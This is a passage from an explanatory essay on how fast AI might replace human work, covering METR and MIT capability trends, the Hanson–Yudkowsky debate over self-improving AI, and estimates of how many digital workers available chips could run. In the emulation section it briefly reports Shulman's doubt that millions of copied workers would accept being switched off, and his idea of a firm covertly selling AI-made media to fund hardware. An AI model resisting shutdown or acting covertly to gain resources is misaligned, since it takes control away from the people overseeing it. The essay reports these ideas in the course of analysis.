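The MIT study has the shortest doubling time and by far the slowest rise. METR's original results don't imply a very sudden change either, since the rise would take more than four years, long enough for many people to retrain or retire. A rise that takes about two years would be much harder to prepare for, particularly if employers ignored AI until it succeeded at least half the time.

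According to Faisal, recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish software tasks that take a person about a working week. The update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), also includes work that calls for judgment. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models did worse on that work. METR's staff asked models to design new tests of AI and found none of the designs useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Models that can finish week-long programming tasks evidently still can't do all the shorter tasks in the same research job.

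The working-week figure is also less certain than the trend. In *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, the blogger ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty about how long tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10%, but the horizons would change by a factor of 2.3 if METR's human times were systematically off by as much as individual people's times differ. A 40-hour horizon could then be anywhere from 17 to 92 hours.

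Part of METR's curve is also flat. Nguyen and Fithian (2026) analysed 228 of METR's tasks in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* and found that tasks taking people 2 minutes were hardly easier for AI than tasks taking 30 minutes. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one therefore took much less progress than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

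### Strict pass marks and forgiving readers

The curve may be steeper partly because METR's software tasks have strict pass marks. A computer scores them, and Kwa and colleagues turn any partial score into a pass or a fail. One eight-hour task is to make a trading simulation run 30 times faster without losing any of its functions. If the pass mark is 30, a version that runs 25 times faster fails, even though a client might be very happy with it. By contrast, a manager could accept the training programme for supervisors despite one weak section.

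Mistakes also do more damage in a program, where later steps often depend on earlier ones. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) considers whether an agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of a task. If so, an agent that succeeds on half of one-hour tasks should succeed on a quarter of two-hour tasks and only 0.1% of ten-hour tasks. METR's slope implies about 12% at ten hours, so real agents do better than this model predicts. They may notice and correct some of their mistakes.

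The difference probably depends more on the form of the test than on the occupation. Software as a subject doesn't explain it, because the slope for computing and mathematical jobs in the MIT study was −0.29, close to the average. The curve for programmers' work was also flat when the model only had to write a short answer for someone to read.

The MIT test may make long tasks too easy. Designing a training programme could take a person a week because it involves interviewing managers, checking the budget and rewriting the plan after objections. The model gets the facts in 150 words and has to produce a plausible plan in 700. Mertens and colleagues argue that the word limit should, if anything, hurt the longest tasks most and make the curve steeper. They also point out that 84% of the answers were under 600 words. But a short answer leaves out most of the work that fills a person's week,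 so the flat curve doesn't show that a model could have done that work step by step.

Random errors in the raters' guesses about task length could also flatten the curve by blurring the relationship between length and success. The researchers calculate that the typical guess would have to be wrong by a factor of 5.5 to turn METR's slope into theirs, which they consider implausible. However, Kwa and colleagues found that contractors took 5 to 18 times as long to fix software as its maintainers did. That is a difference between two groups rather than a random error, but it shows how much the time a task takes depends on who does it. Wrong guesses probably explain some, but not most, of the difference between the two curves.

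Human judges are sometimes stricter than computers. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that its tasks are "cleaner" than real work, and that AI agents do substantially worse when someone judges the whole result instead of running an automatic test. For example, a program can pass every test but be too badly organised for a colleague to maintain.

### Sudden changes hidden in an average

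A smooth average can hide sudden changes in individual tasks. Suppose AI succeeds 60% of the time across 100 tasks, and 70% a year later. It may have become slightly more reliable at all of them. Or it may have started out succeeding every time at 60 tasks and failing every time at the other 40, then mastered ten of those 40 during the year. In the second case, the people who did those ten tasks experienced a crashing wave, because AI went from always failing at their work to always succeeding within a year.

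These cases are hard to tell apart in the MIT study, because it collected only one answer to each example from each of just five models. METR's agents tried the same tasks repeatedly, and Nguyen and Fithian found that an agent's attempts at a given task either all succeeded or all failed in 83% of cases, compared with about 60% if its chances had depended only on the length of the task. So at least in software, AI usually either succeeds consistently at a particular task or fails consistently.

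In the MIT data, a task's length only weakly predicts whether AI can do it. Some other property, such as how much the task depends on exact arithmetic, might predict success better and produce a steep curve. Similar gains across most job families are evidence against a very large wave, such as all legal work changing in one year while sales work stays the same, but they don't rule out many small waves.

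In most occupations, many small jumps in AI ability at different times would feel much like a steady rise. AI might take over a bookkeeper's bank reconciliations one year and start answering customers' invoice questions the next. A person who does one kind of task all day has less protection from a sudden jump, as AT&T's operators found when their city switched to dial telephones.

### From an acceptable answer to a job

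The success rates apply only to tasks that GPT-4 had already judged suitable for AI. The screening removed 37% of the O*NET tasks, many of them physical. If AI could do none of those, a 60% success rate on the rest would mean success on about 38% of all tasks. Even that is a high estimate, because an example may cover only the written part of a task, such as writing instructions for repairing a boiler but not doing the repair.

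The examples also leave out job-specific training. GPT-5 had to put everything the model being tested needed into the description, so that model never had to find a file, ask a colleague or know that a certain customer always pays late. The best models in the MIT study produced acceptable answers to about 70% of the tasks, but when Epoch gave newer models whole assignments from its own work, none met its standard for employees on any assignment. Epoch probably set a higher standard than "minimally sufficient", but it also asked for finished work in real files.

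A rater's approval of an AI answer doesn't show that an employer would use AI for that task. The raters lost nothing if they approved a bad answer, whereas a hotel manager who approves a bad staff rota may not have enough people to clean the rooms. Mertens and colleagues say they measured ability rather than use, and that connecting AI to a firm's systems may cost too much, especially for small firms. Mertens told MIT Sloan that strong results on many tasks don't mean "entire occupations will simply disappear", because many jobs include tasks that language models can't do.

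### Extending the trend to 2030

If the trend continues, the best models will complete most of the study's tasks at a minimally sufficient level 88–97% of the time by 2030. The projected range is 85–96% for average-worker quality and 78–91% for superior quality. These figures are extrapolated more than four years from a curve fitted to about 15 months of model releases, assuming the curve keeps its shape.

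The projection has been fairly stable so far. A preliminary version in April, based on just over 3,000 tasks, projected success rates of 80–95% by 2029, according to ZDNET's *New MIT jobs report* (2026). The July equation, based on roughly twice as many tasks, gives about 85–93% for the start of 2029.

At an 88% success rate, about one answer in eight would still need correction, and an employer that couldn't tell which one would have to check all eight. A newsletter essay about the April version, *Rising Tides*, objects to optimistic summaries of the study for this reason. It points out that the researchers themselves thought near-perfect performance might be years away, and that widespread automation might be some way off in work where mistakes have serious consequences. In the July version, the researchers estimate that AI could reach a nearly perfect success rate at average-worker quality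 by 2035.

Mertens and colleagues call their projection an upper bound because chips, money or new ideas could run short. Newer evidence makes that label doubtful. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research. Its main finding, as summarised in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), is that capabilities are advancing about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. AI's contribution to research probably accounts for most of the increase. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't fully check the estimate.

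The newest models in the MIT study came out in August 2025, before this acceleration. If the study's trend continued, the best models would reach 90% success on 1.5-hour tasks in autumn 2028. If their log-odds of success have risen twice as fast since October 2025, they would reach that level in spring 2027. METR's estimate uses a different measure of ability and covers one company, so it may not apply to written office tasks. Neither study can show whether AGI would break the pattern. But if abilities rose twice as fast, workers and governments would have half as long to prepare, even if progress stayed steady.

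## The Hanson–Yudkowsky dispute: many small advances or one large one

The MIT study measured existing models, so it can't show whether a later one will leap ahead. Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist, debated that possibility in 2008 on their shared blog, Overcoming Bias. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Yudkowsky worked, later published their posts as a book, *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013).

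Hanson and Yudkowsky both expected AI to transform the economy eventually. Yudkowsky thought one AI project could improve its own software so quickly that it left the rest of the world behind, which they called going "foom". Hanson thought many firms would share the progress because innovation is rarely "lumpy", meaning that a few large advances seldom account for most of the gains. AI should take over jobs a few at a time if Hanson is right, but it could become able to do most of them at about the same time if Yudkowsky is.

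### Thousands of small insights

Hanson began with an imaginary company, UberTool, that uses its tools to build better tools until it can dominate most industries. The closest real example he knew of was Douglas Engelbart, a computer pioneer whose team demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing in 1968. Engelbart understood earlier than almost anyone that computers could help people build better computers, but he lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and his team broke up. Hanson doubted that even a look at modern software would have helped Engelbart much, because good tools also need thousands of small insights from the people who build and use them.

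Hanson also expected rivals to catch up by copying. He counted three great past accelerations (the arrival of humans, farming and industry) and argued that each spread its gains more widely than the one before. Chimpanzees couldn't borrow the genes that made humans more capable, but farmers could learn from their neighbours, and countries could imitate British factories. AI companies can hire each other's staff and read each other's research, so it seems plausible that their gains would spread in a similar way.

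In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, a 2019 interview, Hanson added evidence from other fields. The best locomotives improved fairly smoothly from about 1800, and the largest jumps made up a small part of the total improvement. In every academic field, the most-cited papers receive a relatively small share of all citations. The citation evidence is weak, though, because citations don't measure how much a discovery improved anything.

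Lumpiness also affects how much warning people get. Suppose AI will arrive in one lump at an unpredictable time, after an average wait of 200 years. The chance of it arriving next year is then about half a percent, and nothing that happens beforehand changes that. If it needs many small advances and researchers are only halfway there, it almost certainly won't arrive within five years. Hanson thought at the time that AI able to match people was at least a century away. That forecast now looks far too slow, since models can finish software tasks that take a person a working week. But they reached that level through a long series of releases, which fits his view that progress comes from many small advances.

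### An AI that improves itself

Yudkowsky replied that a computer mouse doesn't design better mice. Engelbart's tools made people somewhat more productive, but people still had to do most of the work of improving the tools. But if an AI could improve its own software, each improvement could help it find the next one.

Whether this leads to a jump depends on a number, k, which is how much further improvement each improvement produces. Yudkowsky's example was an optimizing compiler, a program that makes other programs run faster. Suppose it makes itself 20% faster and uses the time saved to look for more improvements. If k is 0.2, it gains another 4%, then 0.8%, and so on:

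0.2 + 0.04 + 0.008 + … = 0.2 / (1 − 0.2) = 0.25

The compiler never gets more than 25% faster. But if k is 1 or more, the gains don't shrink and the total has no limit. Yudkowsky compared this to the first nuclear reactor, which physicists built in Chicago in 1942 by stacking layers of uranium and graphite. With the 57th layer, each splitting atom caused an average of 1.0006 others to split. The reaction would have died away at an average of 0.9994, but at 1.0006 it doubled every two minutes for 28 minutes, becoming about 16,000 times as intense.

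A small last step, such as adding compute, could therefore have an enormous effect. Yudkowsky imagined an AI that would need fifty years to make the improvements it had already identified. If it earned enough money to rent 10,000 times as much compute, and that made it only ten times as fast, it would need five years. Every later improvement would also run on the larger system.

Hanson objected that this argument rests on one feedback loop and leaves out everything that slows it down. Economies are full of things that speed each other up, yet they usually grow at a steady exponential rate. He estimated that an AI that went from unimportant to ruling the world in a week would have to double its abilities about sixty times, or once every three hours. Yudkowsky replied that he expected some years of work before the critical point, and that his argument would still hold if the rapid part took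 two years. Hanson said that in that case people might notice after one year and stop it.

Neither Hanson nor Yudkowsky had a working example. The best candidate was EURISKO, a 1980s program that could rewrite its own rules, including its rules for rewriting rules. It won a war-game championship, but then its improvements tapered off. Yudkowsky reasonably took this to show that EURISKO's k was below 1, but it doesn't show that another program's k would be above 1.

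### What copying would do to wages

Hanson tested his view on whole-brain emulation, the form of AI he understood best. An emulation would be software made from a scan of a particular person's brain, able to work as that person does. Nobody can make one yet. Emulation is useful for thinking about workforce replacement because an emulation would start with a person's full range of skills, and anyone with the file could copy it.

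Hanson expected dozens of groups to try to build an emulation once an attempt with a 1% chance of success cost less than a billion dollars. The first working emulation might cost more to run than any worker earns, so it would replace nobody. Its makers would cut the cost, mostly through many small savings, and start selling copies once a copy cost much less than a human worker in some profession. Regulators might take months or years to approve the copies, and customers would need time to reorganise their work.

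Carl Shulman, who wrote guest posts for the debate, explained how pay would then fall. Suppose an accountant earns $40 an hour and a copy costs $5 an hour to run. The first seller can charge $39. But as long as the price is above $5, sellers can make money by running more copies, so the price falls towards $5. An accountant who needs $15 an hour to live on then has to find clients who will pay extra for a person. If chips are scarce, they cost more to rent and wages fall more slowly.

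The copies wouldn't get rich, because they would spend nearly all their earnings on hardware rent. Most of the money would go to the hardware's owners and to the investors who had paid for the scanning and training.

Shulman then considered what happens when the work changes. If new tax rules take 2,000 hours to learn, a company has to teach only one copy, then duplicate it. The retrained copies earn more, so they can outbid the old ones for hardware. Shulman imagined millions of copies of a programmer called Alice, all experts in one programming language. When customers switch to another language, copies of Bob, a programmer who knows that language, take over every server the Alices were using.

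Even a small upgrade can replace an entire workforce of copied AI workers. AI companies already replace their models this way, as OpenAI did when it made GPT-5 the default in ChatGPT. Human accountants, however, lose work mainly to the first version that is good enough, and later versions mostly replace earlier software.

Shulman doubted that millions of Alices would accept being switched off. Hanson suggested several ways to avoid a revolt, including introducing new versions gradually and training copies of the same person in different skills so they wouldn't all become obsolete at once. Introducing versions gradually would also give human workers more time, although he didn't propose it for that reason.

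Economists often say that comparative advantage would keep people in work. Even if machines are better at everything, people can specialise in whatever they are least bad at. Yudkowsky pointed out that an employer also has to train people, supervise them and check their work. If a person's work is worth $2 and checking it costs $3, nobody will hire them at any wage.

### Whether the first firm would take over

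Shulman thought the first company with cheap emulations could pull away from its rivals. It could run a copy of one of its own engineers for less than it would cost to hire another, and the copies could study at high speed before getting to work. The company's research would then depend on how much hardware it had, rather than on how many experts it could recruit. He described its progress with an equation:

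ds/dt = h × e(s)

Here s is the total research done so far, in researcher-years, h is the amount of hardware, and e is the number of emulated researchers that each unit of hardware can run. Research makes the emulations more efficient, so e depends on s.

Shulman left the form of e open. A simple choice is e = c × sʳ, where c is a constant and r is how many times efficiency (e) doubles when total research (s) doubles. If r is 1, research doubles at regular intervals. If r is less than 1, each doubling takes longer than the last, and if r is more than 1, each takes less time. More hardware speeds up research in all three cases. If r is 1, a company whose research doubles every year could double it about every five weeks with ten times as much hardware.

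Shulman suggested that the company could pay for the hardware by selling music, games and books online without saying who had made them. He thought it more likely that a government would find out and take over the project.

Hanson called this a basic economic confusion. Suppose the company can rent out a copy for $39 an hour. When it uses the copy for its own research instead, it gives up the same $39 an hour that a rival would pay to rent it. Low running costs make the company richer but don't make its research any cheaper than the rival's. James Miller, another guest contributor, added that a rival with a worse design could borrow money to catch up if investors expected it to be profitable.

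Shulman answered that the leader could keep its design secret and not rent out its copies, so rivals couldn't buy the same research at any price. The disagreement is therefore more about secrecy than economics. AI companies now both withhold and share their models. OpenAI held back o3 for months, while Moonshot published Kimi K3's model file.

A better product may take years to win the market, even when anyone can buy it. In a 2011 debate with Hanson, Yudkowsky recalled Shulman's argument that everyone would buy from whichever supplier's emulations ran 10% faster. He also cited a study in which some factories were five times as productive as others, and the least efficient took ten years to go out of business. He conceded that a 10% lead probably wouldn't be enough in practice, "but only because the market is inefficient".

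### How often technologies jump

AI Impacts, a group that researches the future of AI, looked for sudden jumps in the history of technology and measured them in years of progress at the earlier rate. For example, if a chess program's rating normally rises by 50 points a year and a new version adds 300, the jump equals six years of progress. In 2007, computer chess actually made slightly more than five years of progress at once.

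Jumps of more than about ten years' progress appear to be rare. AI Impacts had verified around five and knew of several other likely cases, but its search was unfinished. It excluded inventions that were the first of their kind, because going from no scooters to one scooter would count as an infinite jump. We can't estimate a probability from five cases without knowing how many technologies might have jumped and didn't, but the cases suggest that anyone predicting a large jump in AI needs a specific reason to expect one.

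Copying can make an existing jump in AI capability much more important, but it doesn't create one. A company that builds one AGI could soon be running a huge number of them, but AI Impacts points out that this is true of all software. When someone writes a better audio player, it can spread to millions of computers, but those computers already have one that is only slightly worse. Similarly, if a model that can do 61% of a clerk's work replaces one that can do 60%, the change is small however many copies there are.

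This answer is convincing about ability but less so about jobs. Translators who post-edit machine output could lose all their remaining work to a slightly better program if it were the first that customers trusted without a check. A large improvement can also have no visible effect on jobs, as when Google's translation program improved in 2016 without a visible break in national employment figures.

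### One missing ability in many jobs

Yudkowsky's best argument for sudden replacement is that human skills depend on the same underlying abilities, such as planning, forming hypotheses and using abstract ideas. He argued that expecting an AI to do biology research like a person but be unable to learn other jobs is like expecting an economy to make toasters but not dishwashers or light bulbs. This argument doesn't require AI to improve itself.

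Suppose AI lacks just one ability for each of fifty jobs. Automating them all would take fifty advances if each job needs a different ability, but only one if they all need the same ability. The most obvious candidate for a shared missing ability today is learning on the job, which Dwarkesh Patel considers the main thing AI lacks. An AI that learned an employer's work as well as a new recruit does could suddenly become useful in thousands of occupations. But researchers might well develop a poor version of this ability first, and it would probably be good enough for some jobs years before others.

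Yudkowsky also pointed out that people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, which suggests a common factor behind intelligence. Hanson replied that the correlation could have other causes, such as differences in brain chemistry that affect every task. He saw little reason to think that clever people's brains have a design feature that other people's lack.

Hanson's *How Lumpy AI Services?* (2019) distinguishes lumpy innovation, where progress comes in large steps, from lumpy tasks, where one system has to do many things because splitting them up would be inefficient. It discusses a report by the engineer Eric Drexler, who expected many specialised AI services from different firms instead of one general AI.

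Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, disagreed with Drexler. He expected a single general AI to do better at most tasks once someone could build it, because in image recognition and language processing, systems that learned a whole task had beaten systems people had assembled from separate parts. Hanson answered that people have often overestimated how large firms would become, and how easy it is to write large programs without dividing them into parts. Firms usually keep work in-house when it needs close coordination and buy the rest from others.

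Shah has been closer to the truth about the models, since developers now train one large model that can write code, translate and answer customers' questions. Hanson and Drexler were closer about the products. A customer-service assistant, for example, still needs its own instructions, records and permissions. An improvement to the shared model can therefore help with many kinds of work on the same day, even if some employers take much longer than others to use it.

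### Why small steps can still be fast

If a new upgrade each week took over another 1% of today's jobs, AI would do all of them in less than two years without a single large step. Hanson's view that progress would be gradual allowed for it to be fast. In the 2011 debate he agreed that growth could speed up enormously across the world, and said the real issue was "how local will it be?" In 2008 Yudkowsky took him to be predicting an economy that doubled every month, which would make it about 4,000 times as large after a year.

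Tom Davidson's 2023 model shows how AI could advance quickly without a sudden breakthrough. Its median estimate was about three years between automating 20% and 100% of cognitive tasks, weighted by economic value. In the model, companies spend more on training while chips and software improve, and AI does a growing share of the research behind those improvements. Davidson's central assumption was that training AI to do every task would take about 10,000 times as much effective compute as training AI to do 20% of them. Effective compute counts better software as if it were extra hardware. It would have to grow about twentyfold a year to increase that much in three years. The model is more than three years old, so it is better read as an illustration of a gradual path than as a current forecast.

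Forethought, where Davidson now works, later estimated that if AI took over AI research completely, there would be about a 60% chance of compressing three or more years of progress into one, and about a 20% chance of compressing ten or more. Forethought assumed that the researchers' supply of chips stays fixed, so all the extra progress comes from better software. It also assumed that software progress speeds up by a factor of 2 to 32 as soon as AI takes over, and that software efficiency has some limit.

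The other main assumption is r, which also appears in the version of Shulman's equation above. Forethought used a range of 0.4 to 3.6, so its simulations include both research that gradually slows down and research that keeps accelerating. The 60% therefore summarizes the researchers' uncertainty about a situation that hasn't happened yet. METR's estimate that progress at Anthropic has roughly doubled in speed is evidence that AI can accelerate research, but people there still do part of the work.

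Fitting three years of AI progress into one wouldn't necessarily mean a sudden jump in every job. On the MIT study's trend, the best models' success rate on 1.5-hour tasks would rise from 69% to 88% in that year, compared with 77% at the usual pace. Workers would have much less time to adjust, but they would still see the change coming. Forethought's estimate is about AI's abilities, and even if those improved that quickly, a fixed supply of chips could limit how many copies employers could run.

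People still disagreed widely in 2026. MIT FutureTech's *New MIT research overturns prior view about how AI capabilities could overtake* (2026) contrasts Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei's prediction that AI could surpass "almost all humans at almost everything" shortly after 2027 with findings that AI still failed at more than 95% of remote freelance projects. *What will be left for us to work on?*, a talk that treats AI as a "normal technology", takes self-improving AI seriously but argues that no laboratory achievement will suddenly put everyone out of work. This argument is more likely to hold for firms that have not yet reorganised around AI than for those that have.

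Opinions about whether AI is useful can change faster than its test scores. According to 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, the well-known programmer Andrej Karpathy called AI agents "slop" in October 2025 and reversed his view two months later. Between late September and late November, Anthropic's best score on the software-repair test rose by less than four points. Karpathy may have been using other companies' models or learned to use agents better. But if many employers change their minds about the same release, their workers could face a sudden change even if the developer made only a small advance.

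## How many digital workers OpenAI's computers could run

Thousands of employers could start using the same AI release in the same month only if there were enough chips to run all the copies. In *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?*, Epoch AI researchers Denain, Ho and Sevilla (2025) estimated that OpenAI had the hardware for about 7 million "digital workers". Each digital worker is enough computing to match one person's working day, but only on tasks the model can already do. For comparison, the world's largest employer has 2.1 million people. The researchers called the calculation speculative and gave a 90% range of 400,000 to around 300 million.

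### From chips to working days

In autumn 2025 OpenAI had chips equivalent to about 1.1 million of Nvidia's H100s. About 44% of them, or 480,000, ran models for users, while the rest trained models or ran experiments. Chips run far below their top speed when they answer users, and Epoch AI assumed they reached 5% to 30% of it. At that rate, the chips serving users could do about 10²⁵ calculations a day. GPT-5, OpenAI's main model at the time, probably needed 100 to 600 billion calculations per token, so OpenAI could produce roughly 10 to 100 trillion tokens a day.

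The researchers also estimated daily token output from the number of messages. ChatGPT was probably sending about 4 billion messages a day, which at 4,000 tokens each comes to 16 trillion tokens. Businesses that had built GPT-5 into their own software might add another 4 trillion. This second method measures what people asked for, which may be less than the chips could have produced. Combining the two methods gave a median of 19 trillion tokens a day.

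The number of tokens a person uses is harder to estimate, because people think much more than they write. At a thinking speed of about 380 words a minute, an eight-hour day comes to 182,000 words, or roughly 240,000 tokens. If each of these tokens were equivalent to one GPT-5 token, OpenAI could run about 80 million digital workers (19 trillion / 240,000).

But GPT-5 used more tokens than that on METR's software tests, between 100,000 and 1 million for tasks that take a person an hour. At that rate, an eight-hour day would take 800,000 to 8 million tokens, and OpenAI could run only 2.4 to 24 million digital workers. The median of 7 million combines both approaches and implies about 2.7 million tokens per working day. At GPT-5's price of $10 per million tokens written, that day would cost an employer $27.

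An older method compares chips with the human brain, which might perform about 10¹⁵ calculations a second. By that method, OpenAI's inference budget would match only about 116,000 people. Nobody knows how many calculations a brain performs, so counting tokens is probably better. But the result still depends heavily on how many tokens a job needs.

### Halving and doubling the inputs

The table starts from the median and changes one or both of the numbers in the final division.

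| Assumption | Tokens produced per day | Tokens per working day | Digital workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original median | 19 trillion | 2.7 million | 7 million |
| Half as many chips for inference | 9.5 trillion | 2.7 million | 3.5 million |
| Tasks need twice as many tokens | 19 trillion | 5.4 million | 3.5 million |
| Both changes | 9.5 trillion | 5.4 million | 1.8 million |
| Tasks need half as many tokens | 19 trillion | 1.35 million | 14 million |

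Errors of a factor of two are ordinary in this kind of estimate, and two in the same direction would cut the number of digital workers to a quarter. The number of tokens needed also varies by job. GPT-5 can translate a text with far fewer tokens than it would take to represent a human translator's thinking, so the same chips could run many more translators than programmers.

The calculation also divides 24 hours of computing by an eight-hour working day. This is reasonable for work that can be done overnight. If every copy had to work the same office hours, as customer-service agents might, OpenAI could run only about 2.3 million at a time.

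*How Many Digital Employees Can Global Compute Power Support?* (2026), a post on the personal blog 01.me, assumes a similar number of tokens, about 2.9 million for an eight-hour day, but estimates only 6.8 million AI workers worldwide in early 2026. One of its methods starts from AI companies' revenue, about $90 billion a year, so it comes closer to counting the workers customers are paying for than those the chips could run.

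These figures estimate how many digital workers the chips could run, not how many jobs AI could take over. GPT-5 couldn't do the whole job of 7 million people, and more chips wouldn't have helped with the parts it couldn't do. Suppose it could do 30% of a clerk's work. Seven million digital workers could then do that 30% for about 23 million clerks, but employers would still need people for the other 70%. If an upgrade raised the share to 60%, the same chips would cover only about 12 million clerks. A large improvement in ability therefore makes a chip shortage more likely, because each office has more work to hand over.

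### When a training run ends

Training a model involves the same calculations as running it, plus others that adjust the weights. Chips that have just finished training a model can therefore start running it, so the developer already has the hardware for many copies on the day of release. Research and training used the other 56% of OpenAI's chips, equivalent to about 616,000 H100s. If OpenAI had moved all of those to inference, it could have run about 16 million digital workers instead of 7 million.

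But OpenAI would have had to stop developing AI. Denain and Wu found that final training runs took only about a tenth of its research spending on compute in 2024. OpenAI would still need most of the rest for experiments. If the same proportion held in 2025 and a single three-month run used the whole year's share, that run would have occupied the equivalent of about 246,000 H100s. Moving those chips to inference after the run would have added about 3.6 million digital workers, an increase of half, until OpenAI needed the chips to train its next model.

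A developer might also keep many of the copies for itself. The leading AI companies together employed only about 10,000 people in 2025, so 1% of OpenAI's digital workers would have been seven times that number. It isn't clear that so many could usefully do research at once, because someone has to divide the work and combine the results. Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* lists this limit among the reasons automated research might progress more slowly than you'd expect from the number of researchers.

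Harder tasks also use more capacity, partly because the model has more to read. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) estimates how many tokens per second Nvidia's GB200 and GB300 chips could generate if they all ran a model like Kimi K2.6, an earlier version of Moonshot's K3. These chips made up about 40% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025.

| Tokens read for every 1,000 written | Tokens written per second |
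|---|---|
| 8,000 | 20 billion |
| 25,000 | 6 billion |
| 128,000 | 500 million |

Reading 16 times as much text cuts the output to a fortieth. The drop is probably overstated, because the figures are calculated as if each request were new. SemiAnalysis, a chip industry research firm, points out that an agent mostly rereads text that the servers have already processed and stored. However, an agent may also start several helpers at once, each with new material to read.

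Better software and chips, however, increase the number of digital workers that can be run. According to Epoch AI, the price of a given level of AI performance has fallen by about 47% a quarter since 2023, or thirteenfold a year. An employer that is willing to use last year's model can therefore run many more copies for the same money, though one that always uses the newest model saves less.

### How often a new version can arrive

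If training a leading model takes three months, as Forethought estimates, a developer with enough chips for one training run at a time can finish four models a year. Training two side by side wouldn't raise that number, because each would take six months. Anthropic's releases in late 2025 were eight weeks apart, a rate of six or seven a year. To keep up that rate, a developer needs more chips or shorter training runs. Fine-tuning is quicker, but it may produce a smaller improvement.

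Upgrades can therefore arrive faster than the hardware needed to make full use of them. Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* compares that growth with a 2.6-fold rise in raw computing power. Memory and the connections between chips matter a great deal when an agent works on a long task, so counting calculations alone misses much of the improvement. But even at 4.6-fold a year, capacity grows by only about a quarter in eight weeks and takes more than five months to double. If one upgrade doubled the amount of work employers wanted AI to do, many would have to wait for more capacity.

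### Renting chips that other firms also want

Renting makes it much easier for a single firm to start. For example, an insurer with a backlog of claims after storms could rent one server, run 224 copies day and night for two weeks, and then stop paying. At the earlier rough figure of 34 cents an hour per copy, this would cost about $26,000. If the AI handled claims badly, the firm could cancel after a day and would not be left with a server to sell.

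But the server the insurer rents was already either idle or doing something for another customer, so renting it adds no computing capacity overall. Once there are no idle servers left, one firm can get more only if another gets less. If a cloud company has 1,000 servers and its customers want 1,500, it has to raise prices until demand falls by a third, or make customers wait.

The cloud company Nebius raised its hourly rates for four types of Nvidia chip by 17% to 21% from 1 October 2026, according to Scott (2026), in *Nebius (NASDAQ: NBIS) Hikes AI Compute Prices By Up To 21%*. The rent for Nvidia's H100, which came out in 2022, also rose, from $2.69 an hour to $3.28 in the month to 7 September, though one would expect it to fall as better chips appear. Firms that couldn't get enough of the newer chips had turned to the old ones, according to 정 (2026), in *AI칩 품귀에 엔비디아 구형 H100도 귀해져⋯임대료 22%↑*,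 a Korean news report.

Anthropic also rationed use. It reduced how much customers could do at peak hours and encouraged them to work at other times, as Epoch AI noted in May. A firm that translates documents overnight would hardly notice such a limit, but a customer-service department might have to keep human staff for the busiest part of the day.

Prices soon came down again. By mid-October customers were paying $2.74 an hour for an H100, although the median advertised price was $3.53, according to EconoTimes. In late November The Information reported a surplus of servers, which is further evidence that the shortage comes and goes. The shortage may also depend on the customer, since a firm that needs 16 of the newest chips in one place can't use a server full of older ones.

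### Why new capacity takes years

A developer can copy a model in seconds, but manufacturers have to build the chips that run it. Those chips need high-bandwidth memory, which sits beside the processor and feeds it the model's weights. Epoch AI found that Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon together took more than 90% of the world's supply of this memory by value in 2025, and a similar share of the advanced packaging that joins it to the processor. Since AI companies already buy nearly all of both, they can't get much more by outbidding other industries and need manufacturers to expand production.

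The data centres also need electricity. In November 2026 the International Energy Agency (IEA) forecast that data centres' consumption would double by 2030, to about 1,000 terawatt-hours a year. O'Sullivan (2026) reports in *Data centers and AI* that the agency found 93 large AI sites under construction that will need about 50 gigawatts, as much as Great Britain uses at its peak. The sites take two or three years to build, but a new high-voltage line or substation takes about twice as long, so a finished data centre could wait years for power.

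In several large markets, the announced data centres would need more power than the local system now supplies at its peak. Companies probably won't build them all, but the agency still expects about 120 gigawatts of new data-centre capacity by the end of the decade, more than three-quarters of it for AI.

Doubling the electricity supply could more than double the number of copies, because newer chips and software produce more tokens from the same power. Capacity for running agents grew more than fourfold in one year, far faster than electricity use could grow. The shortage of power lines matters most if many employers want many more copies within a year or two, before a new line could be ready.

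*Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming* (Li and Bye, 2026) uses expected shipments of high-bandwidth memory to estimate that the chips produced from 2025 to 2027 could run 33 to 171 million copies of the most capable models at once. An agent can work 168 hours a week, 4.2 times as long as someone with a 40-hour job, so these copies could match the working hours of 140 to 700 million full-time employees. If they ran DeepSeek V4 Pro, an efficient open model, the same chips could match the hours of 8 billion.

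These numbers can't be compared directly with the 7 million, because they cover the whole world's new chips rather than one company's and measure hours rather than work done. An agent that spends an hour on a failed approach counts as much as one that finishes the job. Delays in building data centres could also keep some of the chips in storage. But the estimate suggests that by 2028 the hardware could run more agents than the United States has knowledge workers, who number roughly 100 million.

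### A quarter of businesses use AI

Far fewer employers use AI than could rent it. The share of US establishments (single workplaces, such as one branch of a bank) using AI has reached 25.0%, according to Census Bureau figures cited in *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (Lichtenberg, 2026). That is only 0.4 percentage points above the previous reading, but 2.3 points above what businesses had predicted six months earlier.

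AI use varies widely and is above 60% among computing and publishing firms. More than half of workplaces with over 250 employees expect to use AI within six months, while growth has slowed among those with fewer than ten. The quarter of workplaces that use AI could therefore employ well over a quarter of workers. The Culled Criterion's *Census Data Show AI Spreading Inside Firms Before It Shows in Layoffs*, an AI-assisted summary of a Census working paper, puts AI use at 18% of firms in late 2025 and early 2026, or 32% when larger employers count for more. Two-thirds of the firms using AI used it mainly to help people with their tasks, and only 2% reported cutting jobs because of it.

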